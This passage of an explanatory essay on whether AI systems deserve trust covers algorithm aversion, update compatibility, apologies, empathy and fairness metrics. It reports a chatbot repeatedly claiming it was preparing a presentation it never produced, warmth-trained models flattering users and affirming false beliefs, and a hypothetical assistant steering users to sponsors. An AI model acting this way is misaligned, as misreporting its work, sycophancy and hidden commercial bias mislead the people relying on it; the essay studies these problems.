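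The researchers then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, he has to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. People tended to follow the advice they had read, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority's view. The advice influenced even people who knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it.

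Philosophers disagree about these cases, so neither answer was plainly wrong. People might have followed a human adviser just as readily, as they did in the preprint that Everett and colleagues cite. But a person who argues for the sacrifice one day and against it the next owes her friends an explanation, and they may stop asking for her advice. Each of ChatGPT's users saw only one answer, so they had no chance to notice that its advice changed.

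That experiment used a model from the winter of 2022. Later models are far more capable, but some still contradict themselves. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. A model with this bias may say no when a user asks whether she should report a colleague, then contradict itself by saying no when she asks whether she should keep quiet. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

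A user can test a system's consistency by asking the same question in a new conversation, framed the opposite way. If the answers conflict, the first one was not a settled view, however confident it sounded. Pan and colleagues include a similar test in their definition of reliable reasoning, which requires that a system's independent attempts not contradict one another when it claims certainty. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person.

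### Updates that make a good system worse to work with

An update can make what users have learned about a system out of date, even when it improves the system. A nurse might use a program to answer 100 kinds of question about medicines. The program is right on 80 of them, and she has learned to look up the other 20, so all her final answers are right. The company then releases a version that is right on 85. It corrects 15 of the old mistakes but makes 10 new ones, on questions she had stopped checking. She still looks up only the original 20, so she misses the 10 new mistakes, and her final answers fall from 100 right to 90.

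Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) described this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, in the nurse's case. On three high-stakes prediction tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising new mistakes more heavily during training. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, but the tradeoff may well be worthwhile for a system that people use every day.

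Outsiders can find it hard to tell what an update to a chatbot has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. The test included only prime numbers, but many readers concluded that the model had become much less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly none of them prime. Neither version could really do the task. The model's usual answer had changed, and someone whose work depended on the old one would still have found the product broken.

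Companies could spare users some of this by announcing updates and keeping old versions available for a time. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and to retest whatever the change affects. An announcement alone would give the nurse a reason to start checking again, though she would not learn from it which 10 answers had become wrong.

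### The same mistake every time

The March version of GPT-4 was highly consistent about prime numbers, and it would have looked excellent in a test that used only primes. But consistency is not evidence of accuracy, as the Princeton scores show. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 79.5% of its runs, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, failed on 79.5%, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Yet their outcome consistency scores were 0.83 and 0.76, respectively. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly but tied for the highest consistency score.

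A user who knows the right answers would soon give up on such an agent. Bias is harder to notice. A program that gave lower scores to every loan applicant from one district would keep doing so however often the bank repeated the test or reworded the form. Rejected applicants from that district who compared their results would find that it had treated them all alike. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. The holiday assistant that favours airlines which pay its developer could recommend the same overpriced flight every time.

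## What happens to trust after a mistake?

One wrong answer should lower a user's trust in a chatbot less if she has already checked many of its answers. With the uniform prior, a third mistake lowers the estimated chance that the next answer is right from 97.1% to 96.1% for the pharmacist who found 98 of 100 answers right. For a customer who has checked only three answers, all of them right, one mistake lowers it from 80% to 67%.

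Neither the pharmacist nor the customer necessarily has to change what she does. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the pharmacist's estimate needs to be above 95.2%. It is still above that after the third mistake, though a fourth mistake right afterwards would bring it just below. The customer's estimate was too low from the start, so she should have been checking the answers all along.

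### When one mistake should count for more

These estimates treat every mistake as an isolated accident, but some mistakes reveal a fault that will cause others. Suppose the chatbot reads "mcg" (micrograms) as milligrams and recommends a thousand times the right dose of a thyroid medicine. It will probably do the same for everyone who writes doses that way. The pharmacist should assume that it gets nearly all such questions wrong, though she has much less reason to change her mind about its other answers. She can check whether the mistake was an accident by asking the question again in several wordings and seeing if the mistake recurs.

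A mistake can also be evidence that a system has a bad aim. Suppose the pharmacist thinks there is a 2% chance that the company has biased its chatbot towards a sponsor's painkiller. The chatbot then recommends that painkiller to a patient who shouldn't take it. She estimates that an unbiased chatbot would make this mistake once in 1,000 such questions and a biased one half the time, so the mistake is 500 times as likely if the chatbot is biased. The mistake therefore raises her odds of bias from 2:98 to 1,000:98, a probability of 91%.

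The chatbot's 98 correct answers are evidence against this suspicion only if it could have favoured the sponsor in some of them. If it had passed up five such opportunities, the same mistake would raise her suspicion to only about 24%. She can't know any of these numbers precisely, but a mistake that earns the company money deserves more suspicion than one that benefits nobody.

### Algorithm aversion

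People's reactions to a program's mistakes often cost them money. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and interview ratings. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Those who made or watched predictions also saw the students' true ranks. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

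Participants would have earned $1.78 on average from the model's predictions and $1.38 from their own. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, a result that held in all four experiments that tested it. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

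In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model make predictions. People who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in themselves at 2.70, compared with 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In another experiment, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Those who hadn't seen the model at work expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got only 6. Those who had seen it expected about 15. But a model that disappoints can still be better than the alternative, and people who had seen this one were too reluctant to use it. Even among people who expected more perfect predictions from the model than from themselves,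 55% chose it if they had seen it at work, compared with 63% if they hadn't.

Participants also said that people are better than models at learning from mistakes. That would be a good reason to forgive a person sooner, if the person had a chance to learn. But in the admissions experiment, nobody found out how accurate the paid predictions were until the end, so nobody could learn from their mistakes while making them.

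### A little control over the output

People forgive a model more readily if they can change its output, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles in a maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions, 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10.

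Adjusting a prediction by two percentiles can hardly correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles, so most of the benefit came from getting people to use a better forecaster than themselves. In the last experiment, some people had to use the model's predictions as they were, and others could adjust them. When everyone learned how inaccurate the predictions had been, only those who couldn't adjust them became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their predictions had been slightly better. Control made people's satisfaction depend less on performance. This helped them because the model was good, but it would presumably also have kept them loyal to a bad one.

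Control is more useful when the user knows something the system doesn't. For example, a nurse who has a patient's kidney results may prevent a mistake if she can overrule the chatbot.

### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers calculated the weight each participant put on the advice by dividing the change in her estimate by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes her guess to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45.

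Everyone doing the same task received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' estimates. The researchers told some of them that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, both of which were true.

| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
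| Predict how much someone will like a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 other researchers, they predicted the opposite result on average.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In one experiment, her team used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues but gave people no information about past performance. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. People in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't seen the model make predictions also preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms, then lose confidence when they see the errors.

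The gap between 88% and 66% also shows that some apparent aversion to algorithms is confidence in oneself. Professional experience may add to that confidence. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date, to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, when the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

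Reactions to AI also depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis by Jackson Lu and colleagues of 163 studies that compared reactions to AI and to humans. People preferred AI only if they thought it more capable than a person and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment, as with detecting fraud. They were warier of it for therapy and medical diagnosis. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. With an average that small, people's preference could easily reverse from one task to the next.

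These experiments may overstate how quickly people abandon a chatbot, because Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after every prediction, whereas chatbot users often never see it. Users who do notice mistakes often keep using the chatbot. Beacock, Xu and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). One business owner's chatbot kept telling her it was preparing a presentation for investors, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to produce it. She made the slides herself and went on using the chatbot because she felt it had improved her life so much.

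Errors changed little for the participants who felt that AI had made them more capable. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to learn, because some may have had no trust to lose. An American medical student, for example, said that he had never trusted his chatbot. The study can't show how common his attitude is, because it sampled daily users and would have missed people who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake.

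### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

After a mistake, a system or its maker can apologise, explain what happened, deny responsibility or promise to do better. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a review of studies that tested these four responses with robots. The results were mixed, and when robots failed repeatedly, none of the responses fully restored trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes studies in which denial sometimes did worse than no response, and in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective as mistakes accumulated. Trust fell especially sharply when a robot broke a promise. This reaction is reasonable, because a broken promise gives people a reason to doubt the next one.

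Winning back trust is different from showing that it is deserved. The messages below paraphrase those that *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used after a robot delivered an item to the wrong room.

| Repair | Message | What it offers as evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | The robot mixed up the room numbers | Nothing |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the cameras confused the robot, and staff have cleaned the lens | A cause and a remedy that someone can check |
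| Apology and promise | The robot is sorry and will make sure it doesn't happen again | Nothing until later deliveries |
| Denial | The robot received the wrong room information | A claim that there was no fault to fix, which someone can check |

The study groups the denial with the apology and promise, as messages that offer little information and deflect responsibility. But if the hospital's or hotel's records show that somebody entered the wrong room, the denial is the most reassuring of the four messages, because the robot works as well as before. Without the records, it offers very little reassurance, since a faulty robot could give the same message.

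Failures of competence and failures of integrity call for different responses. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment by Sebo and colleagues in which an apology helped if people attributed the robot's error to a lack of competence. It also cites one by Bai and Chen in which trust recovered least when the explanation for the failure was a lack of integrity. The difference makes sense because skilled people make mistakes, so someone can admit to one and still be good at her job. Admitting dishonesty, however, casts doubt on everything else she has said, including the apology. Denying it doesn't help much either, because a dishonest person would deny it too.

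If a holiday assistant favours airlines that pay its developer, apologising for one overpriced flight would leave the motive in place. Ending the payments would remove it, but the user would need someone other than the developer to confirm that they had ended. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories about how people use computers, concludes that apologies and explanations can be enough after minor failures, while severe ones call for compensation and commitments with clear dates. A standing offer to compensate users is some evidence that the fault has been fixed, because the offer costs the developer more if it hasn't.

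*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from language-model chatbots: a rote one, an empathic one and one that explained the mistake. People broadly preferred the explanation, though preferences varied with the type of mistake and with people's own traits. The experiment used a scripted scene with a single apology. No version had the chatbot correct itself without apologising, so the study can't show that an apology restores trust better than a plain correction.

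Preferring explanations makes sense if they are true, but a language model composes its account of a mistake the same way it composed the wrong answer, and the account may have nothing to do with the real cause. Its promises not to repeat the mistake are just as doubtful. A correction can help for the rest of a conversation because it remains in the text the model is working from. But it doesn't retrain the model, and the next customer may well get the same wrong answer, so trust that returns because of a good apology is unearned.

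New tests are better evidence. Suppose the chatbot had misread "mcg" in one in five questions about micrograms, and the company says it has fixed the fault. If nothing had changed, the chatbot would get 14 new microgram questions right in a row only about 4% of the time, so the pharmacist could be fairly confident in the repair after 14 correct answers. She should also repeat some old questions, in case the update introduced new mistakes. Such tests are less convincing when the fault was a bad aim, because a company that wants to keep favouring its sponsor can remove the bias from just the questions it expects people to check.

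## Does an empathetic system deserve more trust?

Suppose the woman who asks about ibuprofen adds that she has felt low since her divorce. One chatbot opens with sympathy, and another goes straight to the risk of bleeding. She may well trust the sympathetic chatbot more, but she has good reason to only if its sympathy is a sign of better advice.

### Three things called empathy

Psychologists distinguish between cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), affective empathy (feeling it with them) and motivational empathy (acting out of concern for them). These often occur together in people, but can occur separately. A con artist can see that a widow is lonely without feeling sad for her or wishing her well, and a nurse can care for a frightened patient without feeling frightened herself.

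Language models can recognise feelings, at least in the sense of describing them accurately. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation in their lives and rate how strongly they felt each of six emotions about it. Microsoft's Bing Chat judged those emotions from the descriptions more accurately than other people did.

People disagree about whether a model could ever share a user's feelings, or be concerned for her in the sense of wanting her to be well. Its replies can't settle whether it feels anything, because a model trained on human writing could produce "that must be so painful" with or without a feeling behind it. But anyone can check whether a chatbot does what a concerned adviser would do, such as asking what other medicines she takes or telling her something she doesn't want to hear. That behaviour could protect her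 from a bleed caused by a drug interaction, whatever the chatbot feels.

### Why empathy supports trust between people

Kidder argues in *Can the Relationship Between Empathy and Trust Explain Our Distrust in AI?* that empathy helps people decide whom to trust in two ways. A lender who can imagine how a borrower sees things can better judge whether he means to repay. The borrower's own empathy is also evidence of his trustworthiness. Similarly, someone who wants advice about leaving a job has more reason to trust a friend who understands what the job means to him than one who offers platitudes. Her effort to understand suggests benevolence, and her success suggests that she can give advice that fits his life.

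Sympathy is evidence of benevolence only if people who care show it more often than people who don't. Suppose caring pharmacists ask customers how they are coping 80% of the time, and indifferent ones 20% of the time. If a customer thought her pharmacist was equally likely to be caring or indifferent, his question should raise the odds that he cares to 4 to 1. But a developer can train a chatbot to ask this in every conversation, whether the aim is to help users or to keep them chatting. Both figures are then 100%, so the question doesn't change the odds. A chatbot that infers from the woman's message that she fears another bleed has at least shown a skill, but a developer with bad aims could use that skill too.

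Kidder thinks a lack of empathy could also explain algorithm aversion, since people can't imagine being an algorithm and doubt that it can imagine being them. This doesn't fit the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues well. Their statistical model had no empathy in any condition, yet people were often willing to use it until they saw it make mistakes. The explanation works better for moral decisions. Kidder cites a 2022 experiment by Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, in which people preferred a human judge with discretion to an algorithm that rigidly applied fairness principles, even though people had written those principles and could see them.

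Users may also feel empathy for machines. Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, argues that this empathy leads people to treat robots and AI systems as something like other minds, and that trust can then grow as they interact over time. This may describe well how someone comes to trust a companion app, but it doesn't show that the app deserves the trust, because the same person could form the same bond with a worse app.

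### Judging someone without taking her perspective

Sometimes an AI system has to decide whether to trust a person. *The Empathy Gap* (D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney, 2022) argues that people are right to distrust such systems, because a system that can't take a person's perspective is badly placed to judge them. Its main example is GH, a woman who wrote to a *Guardian* advice column in 2020. In 2016 she had missed three payments on a student overdraft while she was living with an abusive partner and had no money of her own. After leaving him she repaid the debt at £60 a month, but the default stayed on her credit file and prevented her from buying a home. The columnist, Anna Tims, saw at once that the abuse excused the missed payments, but the credit score reflected only that GH had missed them.

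Their argument starts from the difference between predicting what someone will do and judging whether he is trustworthy. A friend who fails to turn up at the airport because his partner needs to go to hospital may still be trustworthy. If he had forgotten and turned up only because a radio programme happened to mention airports, that wouldn't show he was trustworthy. To judge him fairly, people have to know his reasons and decide whether they excuse him. D'Cruz and colleagues think people do this by imagining themselves in his position, and that AI systems can't.

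More data wouldn't necessarily help, because a system trained to predict repayments will take account of abuse only if that improves its predictions. It might equally learn that people in Tottenham repay more reliably when the local football team is winning, even though a team's losses don't excuse a missed payment. D'Cruz and colleagues exempt tasks such as recognising melanoma, for which they think a good record is enough, so their argument doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen.

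A bank could reply that it only wants to know whether GH will repay, and that people sometimes can't repay through no fault of their own. D'Cruz and colleagues answer that people inevitably experience a refusal as a judgement of their character, and that unjustified distrust can demoralise them until they become less trustworthy. This is a serious harm, but a bank could reduce it by explaining that a score is a forecast of repayment, not a judgement of blame.

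Human empathy also has faults. People empathise more easily with members of their own group, so an applicant's chances could depend on whether the loan officer resembles her. D'Cruz and colleagues accept this. They even cite a model that used only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates, yet predicted who would fail to return to court better than almost all human bail judges. They still want an empathetic person involved in judging trustworthiness, because only a person can recognise an excuse.

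That last claim was more convincing in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, than it is now. A current language model can read GH's letter and write that abuse excuses missed payments. A defender of the argument could say that the model is only repeating what people have written about abuse, without seeing anything from GH's side. But GH needs a decision that takes account of her excuse, and a bank could test whether the system can make one. The bank could give it 200 pairs of letters from people with identical payment records, each pair containing one real excuse and one poor one, and count how often the system's judgements match those of thoughtful people. Good results, even on unusual excuses, would answer much of the objection.

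D'Cruz and colleagues also propose using prediction without judging anyone. Systems could forecast which kinds of help would enable people to do what others trust them to do. That help might be taxi vouchers for people who depend on unreliable buses, or text messages that remind defendants of their court dates.

### Do people feel heard by AI?

*Feeling heard* describes the feeling as having the chance to say what one wants to someone who seems attentive, empathetic and respectful. The feeling depends on how the listener seems, so a person can feel heard even when nobody is listening.

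Participants in Yin's experiment described their situations, and each then received a reply written either by Bing Chat or by another participant, whom the researchers had asked to make the recipient feel understood. The researchers told each recipient, sometimes falsely, that the reply came from an AI or from a person, which let them separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. The averages below, on a seven-point scale, come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalyses the researchers' public data on 455 people. The connection score averages ratings of closeness, connection and trust.

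| | AI's text | Person's text | "AI" label | "Human" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Connection to the writer | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, by 0.57 points, but labelling a reply as AI lowered that rating by 0.68. The label had about the same effect whether a human or an AI had written the reply, so the two effects nearly cancel when replies are labelled honestly. For connection, which includes trust, the label lowered ratings by more than the AI's text raised them, so honestly labelled AI replies scored about 0.3 points below human ones.

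The people who wrote the human replies had no training, and professionals might have done better. However, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments, with 556 people in all, in which raters found AI's replies more compassionate than people's, including those of expert crisis responders in a later experiment. These raters were reading about someone else's troubles, and might have felt differently about a reply to their own.

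Later experiments confirmed the effect of the label. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies written by AI, and some were told that a person had written theirs. People rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, but less so if they suspected that the writer had used AI. In the first study, the difference in empathy ratings was about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a newer model and 272 people, and found a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

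In Zhao's replication, the label had no clear effect on how well participants thought the writer understood them, but it did affect how much they thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. This makes sense, because readers can tell from a reply whether it shows an understanding of their situation, but they have to rely on what they know of the writer to judge whether the writer felt or cared about anything.

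Yin told her university, USC (2024), that the research had found "a bias against AI". But "bias" may be the wrong word if people want someone to care about them and then learn that the reply came from a machine. The philosophical paper *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects to judging empathy by the recipient's attitude at all, noting that therapy can help people even if they have a low opinion of psychologists. The same reasoning applies to favourable attitudes, since someone who feels cared for may be mistaken.

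People often prefer empathy from a person when they have a choice. Rubin's participants consistently chose human contact when they wanted emotional engagement, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found the same preference even though participants rated the AI's replies higher.

Labels also affect how reliable advice seems. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, with 1,050 people, advice seemed 0.27 standard deviations more empathic and 0.28 more reliable when labelled as human than when labelled as AI. It did not seem any easier to understand. The similar size of the two effects suggests that perceived empathy and reliability may go together, but it doesn't show that either causes the other.

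Low expectations of AI can also make its support more comforting. In a pilot study reported in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 199 Americans rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.69 out of 7 and people's at 6.41. They also thought AI was much less capable than people of judging them negatively. In the first main experiment, 600 people imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, then heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5), and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A later experiment with real conversations found the same pattern.

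These results are compatible with Rubin's, since people can feel safer talking to a listener they find less caring. The experiments covered only minor slights and measured people's feelings immediately afterwards, but the relief may matter more in serious cases. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* quotes a 20-year-old man who opened up to ChatGPT about his father's death because he didn't feel he was a burden. Opening up also makes people more vulnerable. Even if a chatbot doesn't judge them, the company that owns it may keep what they write.

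### Training five models to be warm

The experiments on feeling heard measured how people reacted to replies, but not whether the replies gave good advice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made language models warmer and then measured how often the models were right. The paper defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions.

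The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation, and told it to preserve the reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, then fine-tuned five models on the warm versions: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself. Human raters agreed that the fine-tuned models were warmer.

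The original and warm models then answered the same four sets of questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human grades.

| Collection | Questions | What it tests | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 500 | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | 125 | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
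| TriviaQA | 500 | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and wrote that declassified American documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

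A loss of this size could easily change whether a chatbot is worth following. If 97.1% of its medical answers are right and nobody checks them, acting on them does more good than harm overall as long as a wrong answer does no more than about 33 times as much harm as a right one does good. If its error rate rose by 8.6 points, that limit would fall to less than 8 times.

The researchers also added remarks about the user to the questions. When a remark expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no clear difference, while deference towards it narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. In other questions, the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Both kinds of model then made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points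 higher if the user also expressed an emotion. The woman who mentions her divorce and says she thinks ibuprofen is safe would be asking the kind of question on which the warm models were least reliable.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth caused the extra errors. They fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models also made consistently fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions tested. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself caused the extra errors.

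The researchers also tested other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

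The paper's summary has a much larger rise, 10 to 30 percentage points, though the average rise was below 10 on all four tasks. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), has the same average of 7.43 points and the same headline range. Neither version includes an explanation of how the range was calculated. It probably describes particular models in the conditions that affected them most, since the averages for sadness and for false beliefs fall just inside it. For a plain question to a typical model in the study, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

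A rise of 5.4 percentage points can sound smaller than it is, because it more than doubles an error rate of 4%. On average, error rates rose by 60% of their original level. The preprint and the published paper describe the effect of sadness differently because they use different baselines. The preprint compared 11.9 points with 6.8 and said that sadness "nearly doubled" the gap, while the published paper compared 11.9 with 7.43 and says that sadness increased the gap by 60%.

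The study didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. But anyone who picked whichever version of a model seemed better intentioned would have picked the less accurate one.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

These results don't show that a warm system has to be inaccurate. Good doctors tell patients unwelcome things kindly, and a model could in principle learn to do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why theirs didn't. People often soften the truth or tell white lies to spare each other's feelings, so a model trained on their writing may associate warmth with agreement. Human raters may also have rewarded warm answers over correct ones in earlier training. Either way, fine-tuning for a warm tone could strengthen the habit of agreeing, even though the rewritten replies were meant to keep the facts the same.

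If the cause lies in what models learn from, developers may be able to remove it. They could train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, or reward warmth and accuracy together. The researchers leave open whether either would work. When they instructed three models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them, the losses were generally smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

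All five models date from 2024, and companies have since released far more capable ones. Greater capability alone may not solve the problem, because the effect appeared in both small and large models. But developers have had time to train newer models to disagree politely, so they may behave differently. Large companies also use more elaborate training than this study did, so the findings apply most directly to smaller companies that build companion or counselling apps by fine-tuning an existing model, as the researchers expect many to do. These companies may train on more intimate conversations than the study used, which could increase the loss.

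A pharmacist could run a simple version of the experiment on the chatbot her customers use. She could ask it a set of questions plainly, then ask them again in new conversations with a sad remark and a wrong guess added. If its error rate rose from 20% to 32%, she would need about 200 questions each way to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from luck. She might need fewer if she compared the two answers to each question, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

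## Do fair systems earn trust?

A loan officer and a loan applicant need different things from a credit score. If the system flags someone as likely to default, the officer needs the flag to be right. The applicant may have good reason to think she will repay, such as years of on-time rent payments larger than the loan payments would be. If so, she needs the system not to flag her.

The applicant also has less choice than the officer. An officer who doubts the score can ask for more documents, but an applicant who needs the loan is vulnerable to the score whether or not she is willing to be. Her trust shows mainly in whether she applies and whether she accepts a refusal. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI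 to help make hiring decisions.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

A system's outcomes are fair if its results compare well across groups, such as men and women. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several ways to make the comparison. She was writing about criminal courts, but the definitions carry over to a bank that refuses everyone its system flags:

- Selection rates are equal if the system flags the same share of each group.
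- Error rates are equal if it wrongly flags the same share of those who would repay in each group (the false positive rate) and misses the same share of those who would default (the false negative rate).
- A score has equal meaning if people with the same score are equally likely to default, whichever group they belong to. This is called calibration. If flagged people are equally likely to default in each group, the system has predictive parity.

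Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Even if a given score corresponds to the same default rate in every group, the flagged members of one group may have worse scores on average than the flagged members of another, and so default more often.

Procedural fairness is about how a decision is made. A bank with a fair procedure applies the same rules to everyone, gives its reasons, lets applicants put their case and corrects its mistakes on appeal. GH, who missed her payments when her abusive partner had left her without money of her own, lacked a fair procedure because she had no way to have her circumstances considered in her credit score. Fair procedures and fair outcomes don't guarantee each other. A bank that chose borrowers by lottery would refuse about the same share of good applicants in every group, but nothing an applicant said could change the decision.

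### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a bank scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. If given a loan, 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B would default. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the applicants who would default and is right about 80% of the applicants it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
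| Good payers flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Flags that are right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Good payers who are flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The loan officer has no reason to complain, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups. But an applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused if she belongs to Group A.

Nobody has to be prejudiced for this to happen. Chouldechova shows that the quantities are tied together:

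FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that would default (its base rate), and PPV is the share of flags that are correct. The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which here means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the share who would repay, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. For Group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for Group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%.

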